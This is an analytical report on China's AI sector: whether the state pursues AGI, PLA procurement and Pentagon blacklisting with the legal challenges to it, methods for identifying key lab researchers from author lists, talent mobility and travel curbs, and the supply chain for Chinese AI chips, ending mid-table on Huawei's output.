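Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most tasks. Some Chinese companies say they want to build it. Alibaba's Wu Yongming said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Analysts disagree about whether the government shares this ambition or mainly wants useful AI throughout the economy.

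*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the Chinese state is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government's 2017 AI plan included theory and models for general AI among its research goals. In October 2018, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that scientists should explore uncharted areas of AI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he urged the Politburo to win the advantage in AI. Local governments were more explicit about AGI. Beijing's city government backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025.

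The local programmes are good evidence of what those cities wanted to fund, but Xi's speeches are weaker evidence. Johnson acknowledges that the 2018 speech did not use the term AGI, and he calls the 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement". He also relies on a June 2025 meeting at which the industry ministry called for coordinated development of "general large models" and industry-specific ones. Johnson takes this to mean that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, but the term "general large model" ordinarily covers existing models such as Qwen.

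The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous. Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that it refers to more broadly capable AI, which may fall below, match or exceed human ability. Counting how often the term appears in policy documents therefore can't show whether Beijing wants human-level AI.

Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. He cited the 2017 plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across the economy. He also said that robots and other AI that acts in the physical world are a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

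Chan partly attributes these priorities to China's shortage of chips and capital. This makes the dispute harder to resolve, because a government that wanted AGI but had too few chips might also promote efficient models and factory robots in the meantime. How Beijing allocates scarce compute would be more informative than its documents. According to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek was still very short of chips in May 2026. If Beijing had been putting AGI first, it would probably have found more chips for China's best-known laboratory.

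State investors took a much larger share of DeepSeek's second funding round than of its first, so the state's priorities may be changing. So far, Chan's view better fits the government's visible spending. Johnson is right that Beijing wants frontier research as well as broad use of AI, and Chan does not really deny this. They disagree about whether the purpose of that research is AGI. Public documents cannot rule out a secret state project.

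### What the military buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its tenders and contract awards. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 for another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen its armed forces.

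The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 1,222 won only one. The study looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two. Traditional defence suppliers won the most work, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. Military AI in China therefore does not come only from state arms companies, and a company may do military work even if it is privately owned.

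According to further research described in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, many PLA projects have short deadlines, which allow cheap and rapid testing. Subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for military use. Some planned systems would identify the political views of foreign populations or predict social unrest.

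The PLA's procurement records can easily mislead analysts about the companies that train frontier models. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. The private company 100 Trust has won some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek's models. But anyone can download those models, so the PLA and its suppliers can use them without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A contract that paid DeepSeek, or a joint project with a military institute, would be much stronger evidence of cooperation. The PLA doesn't publish its most sensitive contracts, so a company that is absent from the public records may still work with it.

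### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of a 2021 US defence law requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The legal definition covers much more than arms manufacturers. It applies to companies that the Chinese military or certain state bodies own or control, companies affiliated with those bodies, and "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. In 2024, Congress expanded the last category to include companies with certain government awards.

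The June 2026 update to the Pentagon's 1260H list added 65 entries, including Alibaba, Baidu and 48 subsidiaries of companies already listed, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The Pentagon had published a nearly identical list in February and then withdrawn it. One notable difference, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), is that the June list kept the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which the February version had left out.

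The table shows the main companies connected with AI in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) and the reasons given for designating them. SASAC manages the state's shares in large companies, MIIT is the industry ministry, and SASTIND oversees the defence industry.

| Company | Role in AI | Links the Pentagon gives |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Models, cloud, chips | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
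| Baidu | Models, cloud, chips | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| SenseTime | Models, image recognition | SASAC (indirect), MIIT |
| Tencent | Models, cloud | PLA (indirect) |
| Huawei | Chips, cloud, models | MIIT, SASAC (indirect) |
| SMIC | Chip manufacturing | Indirect ownership by SASAC |
| CXMT | Memory | MIIT, SASAC (indirect) |
| YMTC | Memory | Indirect ownership by SASAC; MIIT and SASTIND (indirect) |
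| Inspur | Servers | MIIT, SASAC, SASTIND (indirect) |
| Sugon | Servers | MIIT, SASAC and PLA (all indirect) |
| CloudWalk | Face recognition | Indirect ownership by SASAC; a "Little Giant" award |
| Yitu | Face recognition | Indirect ownership by SASAC; MIIT, SASTIND and PLA (indirect) |
| Qihoo 360 | Security software, AI | MIIT, Ministry of State Security |

The three large state telecoms companies, which also run data centres, are on the list because SASAC owns or controls them. The published reasons for listing most of the private companies contain little information. MIIT regulates much of China's technology industry, so almost any large company deals with it, and the notice does not explain what "affiliated" means in each case. Thousands of promising smaller Chinese companies have received the "Little Giant" award. An indirect link to the PLA, such as Tencent's, sounds more serious,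 but the notice gives no project, contract or date that an outsider could check.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun and ByteDance are not on the list. Their absence does not make them more civilian than Alibaba, partly because the law covers only companies operating in the United States. Analysts should therefore check more than one list. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, saying that the company's research helped modernise China's military. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.

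Most American companies can still do business with firms on the Pentagon's list, since a listing is not a sanction in the usual sense. The Pentagon has been unable to sign new contracts with listed firms since 30 June 2026, as Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains. From 2027, it also can't buy their products through other suppliers. A listed company may lose more from the damage to its reputation than from the lost contracts.

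### Xiaomi's two pages

The evidence for such a listing can be weak, as Xiaomi's case showed in 2021. That January, the Pentagon named Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company" under an earlier law, Section 1237, and the listing led to a ban on American investment. According to China Law Insight's *Exploring Relief in the US* (2021), the decision rested on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the industry ministry had honoured Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, as an outstanding builder of Chinese socialism, and the company planned to invest in 5G and AI, which the Pentagon called important military technologies.

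Thompson Hine's *Company Designated as a Communist Chinese Military Company Obtains Court Injunction* (2021) reports that the Pentagon gave the court only a two-page document to support its designation of Xiaomi. The judge found errors in the document and no rational connection between the facts and the legal definition. He blocked the investment ban in March, and the Pentagon agreed in May to remove Xiaomi from its list. The company is not on the 2026 list.

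The current law is broader, so a court can uphold a listing on evidence that shows little about military work. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the appeals court opinion on the drone maker DJI, is an example. The Pentagon relied partly on a news article that named DJI as one of 1,636 officially recognised "technology centres" and described the subsidies these centres receive. DJI argued that the article did not prove it had received any. The court accepted the Pentagon's inference that it had, since the law requires only modest evidence and judges defer to the agency.

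DJI also claimed that Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status. The court did not accept this as a reason to overturn the listing, but if the claim is true, the status is a poor way to identify military suppliers.

In August 2026, the court ruled for DJI on another point, finding that the unclassified evidence did not support the Pentagon's conclusion that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI does so. Four days later, the same court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, notice and a chance to respond before listing it again. Lawyers for the two companies call the rulings major victories in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), though both companies stayed on the list while their cases continued. Also in August, another judge blocked the listing of the biotechnology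 company WuXi AppTec for lack of evidence.

These rulings show that an analyst should check the reasons behind a listing before counting it as independent confirmation of military work. They do not prove that a company has no military ties, because the Pentagon may have good classified evidence, and a court can reject a correct decision that was badly explained.

Alibaba denies any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. In June 2026 it sued the US defense department over the 1260H listing, which its spokesperson called "arbitrary and capricious", as Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026) reported. Baidu called its own listing baseless, and Tencent called its listing a mistake in January 2025.

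On 26 October 2026, Alibaba won a preliminary injunction against a rule that would have denied Pentagon contracts to companies that do business with its lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Alibaba remains on the blacklist while it challenges the designation itself.

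## Which scientists and engineers matter, and how can outsiders tell?

Each of China's leading AI laboratories relies on a few hundred people. Outsiders can usually identify the founders and research heads, because companies announce them and journalists follow their moves. The engineers who keep a large training run going are much harder to find. The departure of the head of Alibaba's Qwen team in March 2026 suggests that a rich company can replace even a famous researcher within months.

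### Founders, research leads, engineers and professors

Founders decide what a laboratory works on and raise the money to fund that work. Liang Wenfeng still controls DeepSeek because its new investors have no votes. A founder can also decide that a laboratory will stop competing at the frontier, as Kai-Fu Lee did when he ended 01.AI's training of the largest models.

Research leads choose methods and divide staff and chips among experiments. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all changed their research leads since late 2025. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reported Liu Dayiheng's promotion in September 2026. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, took over its model division, Seed, in December. The company is trying to catch up with Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division*. Liang Rubo is a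 manager, not an AI researcher, but he can settle disputes between divisions. *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* (Lucia, 2026) describes the change as bringing research, product planning and sales closer together.

| Person | Post | Since | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Founder and chief executive, DeepSeek | 2023 | Founded the hedge fund High-Flyer |
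| Yang Zhilin | Founder and chief executive, Moonshot AI | 2023 | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh |
| Yan Junjie | Founder and chief executive, MiniMax | About 2022 | Vice-president of SenseTime |
| Tang Jie | Co-founder, Z.ai; professor, Tsinghua University | 2019 (Z.ai) | Led the Wudao model project at BAAI |
| Liu Dayiheng | Head of Qwen's language models, Alibaba | September 2026 | Doctorate at Sichuan University; led Qwen's pre-training |
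| Liang Rubo | Head of Seed and chief executive, ByteDance | December 2026 (Seed) | Co-founded ByteDance |
| Yao Shunyu | Chief AI scientist, Tencent | December 2025 | Researcher at OpenAI |

Engineers make thousands of chips work as one machine and fix training runs that go wrong. Few are known outside their companies. One exception is Zhao Chenggang, a lead author of DeepEP, the program DeepSeek published for moving tokens between chips that hold different experts. Another is Zeng Yan, who joined ByteDance as a new graduate in 2021 and later led pre-training for its video generator, according to 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*.

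Professors affect all the laboratories, but slowly, through the students they teach. Tang Jie taught Yang Zhilin at Tsinghua before Yang founded a competitor to Tang's own company. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, moved from Princeton to Tsinghua in 2004 and set up a selective computer science class, from which Tencent's Yao Shunyu graduated. If either professor had retired last year, current models would be no worse, but some future founder might have studied something else.

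### From author list to ranking

Most attempts to find the important people behind a model begin with its technical report. An analyst collects a laboratory's papers, works out which real person each name belongs to, and looks up where that person has studied and worked. The last step is to decide how much credit each author deserves:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + …

Here w is the importance of each paper and c is the person's share of the credit for it. The report on DeepSeek's R1 lists 18 "core contributors" and 176 others. If all 194 share the credit equally, each gets about 0.5 percent. If the core contributors share half of it, each gets 2.8 percent and each of the others gets 0.28 percent. The analyst's choice of weights then makes a core contributor count about ten times as much as anyone else on the list, and outsiders can't check whether that choice is right.

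Outsiders have the most trouble with names. About 30 percent of people in China share five surnames, and names that are clearly different in Chinese characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet. Two AI researchers, both Tsinghua graduates, are called Yao Shunyu. One went from OpenAI to Tencent and the other from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. Their names differ by one Chinese character, which is pronounced the same in both.

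Even Chinese writers can confuse such names. In November 2026, an online account claimed that Qwen's head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left. Qwen denied it and said it would sue. In the denial, quoted in 东方财富网's *阿里千问辟谣Qwen后训练负责人离职* (2026), Qwen pointed out that the account had written 周浩 instead of 周昊, both of which are spelled Zhou Hao in English.

Once the name is right, tracing a career can be easy. TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026) notes that Google's report on Gemini 1.0 lists Zhou as a co-lead of work on factual accuracy, and dates his move to Alibaba to January 2026. Liu Dayiheng's own web page lists more than 50 papers. A researcher's own page is usually better evidence than a software-generated profile, because the researcher knows which papers are theirs.

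The order of names can also mislead. In many sciences the first author did most of the work, but DeepSeek's V3 report lists people alphabetically by given name within each category. Other researchers cite it as "Liu and colleagues" because Aixin Liu comes first alphabetically. The length of a list matters too. Interconnects counted 177 contributors to Qwen3 and more than 3,000 to Google's Gemini 2.5, so a place on Qwen's list is much stronger evidence that someone was important.

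Author lists leave out some staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that DeepSeek thanked 53 staff in data annotation, business, compliance and design in its first large paper but did not list them as authors. Forty of them became authors on later papers, so anyone counting authors would have mistaken them for new recruits.

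Managers such as Liang Rubo and engineers at companies that publish little may never appear on a paper. Analysts can find some of them through published code, patents, job titles and talks. 财联社, a financial news service, identified Zhu Wenjia as a leader of ByteDance's post-training when Zhu spoke at a scholarship ceremony on 5 December 2026. Outsiders cannot identify people who neither publish nor give talks, though a laboratory may depend heavily on some of them.

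### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston's study, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford University published in April 2025, is the best-known use of these methods on a Chinese laboratory. It covers the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from January 2024 to the R1 paper a year later. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue whose software builds a profile of each author's papers, citations and institutions. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 and institutions for 201.

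More than half of the 201 researchers had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for just one year and nine for five years or more. A "Key Team" of 31 people had worked on all five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added the V3.2 and V4 papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
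| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55 percent) | 145 (54 percent) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24 percent) | 80 (30 percent) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Many of the careers in the 2025 study look wrong, most likely because OpenAlex, the catalogue it used, merged people with the same name. The study describes Liang Wenfeng as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to published accounts, he studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and then ran a hedge fund in the same city. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors include Pfizer, a fuel-cell manufacturer and Boston Children's Hospital. One member of the Key Team supposedly spent time at a Japanese pharmacy university. The catalogue also places 15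 authors in the United States in 2025, although most of them had presumably just been working for DeepSeek in China.

A profile that merges three people lists more countries, papers and citations than any one of them has. The true share of authors with purely Chinese careers is therefore probably higher than 55 percent. But the errors weaken the study's argument that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed, because that argument rests partly on their publication records. They also weaken its finding that authors with American experience were the most cited, since merging would produce that pattern even if time in America made no difference.

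The data also err in the other direction, because OpenAlex records only the institutions that people name on their papers. A student who took a master's degree in California and published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

The sample is a little odd because about a quarter of the people on the V3 paper worked only in data annotation, business or compliance. Each of them gets as many citations from it as the engineers do, which explains part of the jump in median citations by 2026. The study also treats the five papers as everything DeepSeek had published, but it leaves out *DeepSeekMoE* and *DeepSeekMath*, two of the company's most influential papers. Still, Damai Dai and Zhihong Shao, who are listed first on those two papers respectively, are both in the Key Team, so counting how often someone appears does seem to pick out important researchers.

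The Key Team also looks stable. Anyone on all seven papers must be on the first five, so an unchanged total of 31 implies that hardly anyone dropped off the author lists in the 15 months between R1 and V4. This is weaker evidence that they all still work at DeepSeek, because the company has credited people who had already left.

### How much does China need American training?

DeepSeek could probably have staffed most of its work without American training. Roughly half of its authors have no recorded experience abroad, and most of those who went to the United States stayed briefly. The update goes further and argues that China now produces researchers on an unprecedented scale who never pass through America. That may be true, but the update's figures show the share of authors with an American affiliation rising from 24 to 30 percent. Some of that increase may come from confusing authors with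 other people of the same name, so the change is weak evidence either way.

Affiliations also don't show indirect dependence on the United States. A student who never leaves Beijing may learn from a professor who trained in America, such as Andrew Yao. Researchers at Chinese laboratories read American papers, and the laboratories hire people from American companies, including Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and Zhou Hao from Google. If those routes had closed ten years ago, the loss would have been larger than the 24 percent suggests. Closing them would probably matter less each year, because more of the teachers and research leads are already in China.

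Yao Shunyu said in January 2026 that China has plenty of first-rate talent but too few people who take risks on new ideas (Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*).

The Hoover studies don't measure how many Chinese researchers go home. According to the update, 70 percent of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, but everyone in the sample had worked on a DeepSeek paper. The sample would have missed someone who took a job at Google and stayed there.

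Measuring how many researchers return to China requires choosing the sample before finding out where they ended up. In 2025, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions. China has enough good researchers to staff several laboratories even though most of this group stayed in America, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that America is losing its best Chinese researchers.

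American laboratories may depend on Chinese-trained researchers at least as much as Chinese laboratories depend on American-trained ones. The Economist reports that, according to a leaked list, half of the researchers at the superintelligence laboratory Meta set up in June 2025 were from China. The magazine also warns against measuring talent by conference papers, as many studies do. Chinese academics need such papers for promotion, while many of the best people in America work at companies that publish little. Counting conference authors therefore probably overstates China's share of the people who build frontier models.

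### Qwen without Lin Junyang

A well-known researcher's departure is the closest outsiders can get to testing how much that person matters. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned on 3 March 2026 and announced it online the next morning. Yu Bowen, the head of post-training, left on the same day, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. Hui Binyuan, who worked on coding models, had left in January. In *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen*, Willison (2026) hoped that the excellent Qwen 3.5 models would not be the team's last good ones.

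Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly why Lin left. *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* (Lu, 2026) quotes a source who blamed Alibaba's habit of making teams compete on the same project. Willison had heard that Alibaba had put a researcher from Google's Gemini team in charge, but could not confirm it.

Alibaba's cloud technology chief, Zhou Jingren, took over temporarily. According to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, Liu Dayiheng, who already ran pre-training, also looked after post-training and coding. Alibaba reorganised its AI work in March, April and June, made Zhou chief scientist, and put the Qwen laboratory under its chief executive, Wu Yongming. Liu formally became head of the language models in September.

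Qwen3.8-Max still came out in August, and Qwen4-Max followed in November, eight and a half months after Lin left. Qwen4-Max beat its rivals on a few tests and was much more efficient than its predecessor. The team would probably have done worse if it had depended on Lin.

This is only one case, with no control group. Qwen has also slipped behind Moonshot and MiniMax since 2025. Losing three senior people may have contributed, but so may three reorganisations and its rivals' progress. Some of the work behind the later models had probably begun under Lin. My best guess is that their departures delayed Qwen by a month or two and China hardly at all, since Z.ai and Moonshot both released stronger models that summer.

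Alibaba could also afford to rebuild the team. *独家丨阿里加码北美招聘，Qwen团队今年已吸纳数百名AI人才* (胡, 2026) reports that Qwen took on several hundred AI staff during 2026 and was recruiting top researchers in North America. A smaller laboratory that lost the same three people might not recover as quickly.

China keeps the skills of researchers who move between its companies. Zhou Chang, a former technical head of Alibaba's large models, left for ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete agreement, according to Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Lin has since founded an AI company, Pragmatik Labs.

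Founders are probably harder to replace than research leads, but none of the five independent laboratories has lost its founder since R1 came out, so there has been no similar test. Many people at DeepSeek understand its methods, but it has only one controlling founder, Liang Wenfeng. His departure might do little harm to the next model but a lot of harm to the one after it.

### Permission to travel

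Chinese officials seem to think individual researchers matter. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Beijing had long imposed such limits at state-owned companies, but they were much less common at private ones. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Tightens Overseas Travel Rules for AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) adds that officials choose whom to restrict based on their strategic value.

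Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted that Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. In September, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk relayed a second Bloomberg report, which said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The requirement did not ban all travel, and it was unclear how many families it affected.

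The published rules are narrower. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the internet regulator says the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. Separate rules on overseas investment, in force since July, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Outsiders can't see the reported lists of names.

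The limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit people already in China. They may also discourage researchers abroad from coming back, because someone who accepts a senior post in Hangzhou could lose the freedom to visit family in California. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might choose to leave China early in their careers. Alibaba can employ some people who don't want to move to China on its North American team.

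### The China Initiative

American policy has also given Chinese scientists reasons to leave. In November 2018, the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Some cases involved real spies, such as Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a jury convicted in 2021 of trying to steal aircraft engine technology.

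Many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding rather than stolen secrets, and several failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an academic at the University of Tennessee. MIT Technology Review collected the known cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

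Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Their 2023 paper, *Caught in the Crossfire*, reports that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Scientists who considered leaving may not have left, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey. Xie's team found a steady rise in moves back to China, but the pandemic, stricter visa rules and better-paid jobs in China affected the same years. The Carnegie figures suggest that few of the best AI researchers left. Of the 100 researchers, 87 stayed between 2019 and 2025, a period that includes most of the initiative. The initiative may have had a greater effect on students who never came, whom neither study counted.

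Critics of the initiative argued that it was unjust because it cast suspicion on people for their origin instead of their conduct, and counterproductive because it drove away scientists America wanted to keep. The Justice Department ended it in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said his review had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under one name had encouraged the belief that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The critics' argument is stronger, because prosecutors could have charged Xu without the programme, and the failed cases did lasting damage to people who had stolen nothing.

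Zegart and Johnston draw a similar conclusion about policy. Their advice, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, is to compete harder for foreign researchers and improve science education at home. The Australian Institute of International Affairs also advises open societies to rely on better funding and carefully designed research security rather than copy China's controls.

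The same objection applies to careless use of author lists. If a catalogue links the wrong person to a military university, a total for 200 authors barely changes, but an official relying on that profile could refuse an innocent scientist a visa. Before drawing conclusions about any individual, an analyst should check the name in Chinese characters and confirm the person's career through a source such as their own web page or employer.

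## Who makes China's AI chips?

Huawei designed about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies shipped in 2025. Most Chinese designers, including Huawei, depend on one foundry, SMIC, and a designer that loses its foundry may find no replacement in China. CXMT is the only large Chinese maker of the memory their chips need. In 2026, a shortage of fast memory limits production more than anything else.

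### From design to server

| Step | Main Chinese companies | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head (Alibaba), Kunlunxin (Baidu), Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX | Nvidia and AMD, as competitors |
| Fabrication | SMIC, factories linked to Huawei | TSMC, until export controls closed most of this route |
| Memory | CXMT, XMC | Samsung, SK Hynix |
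| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics, Huatian | – |
| Manufacturing tools | Naura, SiCarrier, Hwatsing | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Servers | Huawei, Inspur, Sugon | – |

The foundry prints a chip's circuits on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, and cuts each wafer into rectangular dies. US rules keep SMIC from buying ASML's most advanced printing machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes on older ones. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

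In December 2025, SMIC's older N+2 process was still the most stable advanced process in China. Huawei, Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin, Biren, Moore Threads and MetaX all used it for their best chips, according to TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei has since moved to the denser N+3 process for its Ascend 950PR.

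A packaging firm then mounts the dies and their memory on a shared base containing thousands of fine wires. The investment bank JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

Huawei also builds the servers. Each Ascend chip is weaker than a current Nvidia chip, so Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips with optical cables but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The next system, due in the last quarter of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Traffic between distant chips will have to share links, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the chips down.

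Huawei may also make chips itself. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a study for the chip research company SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argue that Huawei owns and runs several new factories and that it created the toolmaker SiCarrier to copy foreign equipment. They estimate Huawei's purchases of manufacturing tools at more than $9 billion. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear who owns the factories.

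### Why large dies fail

Yield is the share of dies that work. Specks of dust and printing errors land more or less at random on a wafer, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. A larger die is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of fatal defects per square millimetre, A is the die's area, and e is about 2.718. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 percent of these dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate.

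This probably explains a change in Huawei's designs. Its 2025 flagship, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect rate, 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. Ignoring the wafer's edges, SMIC would get about 19 good large dies or 62 good small ones from each wafer, so the smaller design gives twice as much working silicon. (Actual yields can be higher, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.)

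### Three ways to count chips

The market research company IDC counted about four million AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Market shares for the first half of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

| Company | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
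|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | 3% |
| MetaX | about 66,000 | 2% | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 | 1% | – |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

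Forecasts for the whole of 2026 differ widely:

- **DIGITIMES.** In April, DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end chips, up 136 percent, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market.
- **TrendForce.** Its June forecast gave Chinese chip suppliers 56 percent of China's AI server market, internet companies' own chips 23 percent and foreign suppliers 21 percent, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.
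- **Bernstein.** In December 2025, this investment research firm expected Huawei to take about 50 percent, AMD 12 percent and Nvidia 8 percent, as TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported.

The analysts count different things. DIGITIMES's figure of 2.123 million chips, a rise of 136 percent, implies that Chinese companies shipped only 900,000 in 2025. That is about half of IDC's count, so DIGITIMES must leave out many simpler chips. TrendForce measures the market for servers, which can hold several chips each. Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia looks much too low given IDC's figure of 34 percent for the first half.

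Market share also depends on whether analysts count units, revenue or computing power. Suppose a customer buys one Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best new chip, and one Nvidia B300:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Price | about $37,000 | about $40,000 | 48% |
| Data read from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 33% |
| Peak operations per second (4-bit numbers) | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion | 13% |

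The $37,000 price for Huawei's chip comes from China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which reported in September that the price had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months. A price rise increases Huawei's share of revenue without adding computing power. It also weakens one of Epoch AI's comparisons, which assumed a price of $20,000. At that price, Huawei's chip and Nvidia's B300 offer equal memory speed per dollar, but at $37,000 the B300 offers nearly twice as much. Chinese customers pay Huawei's price because they can't freely buy the B300.

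Revenue can understate the output of T-Head and Kunlunxin because their parent companies use many of their chips. The research firm Omdia attributes T-Head's high shipments partly to Alibaba's "massive internal demand", according to Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*.

### How Huawei gets to 1.5 million chips

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output in 2026 by tracing its memory, because even a perfect die is useless without any.

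| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
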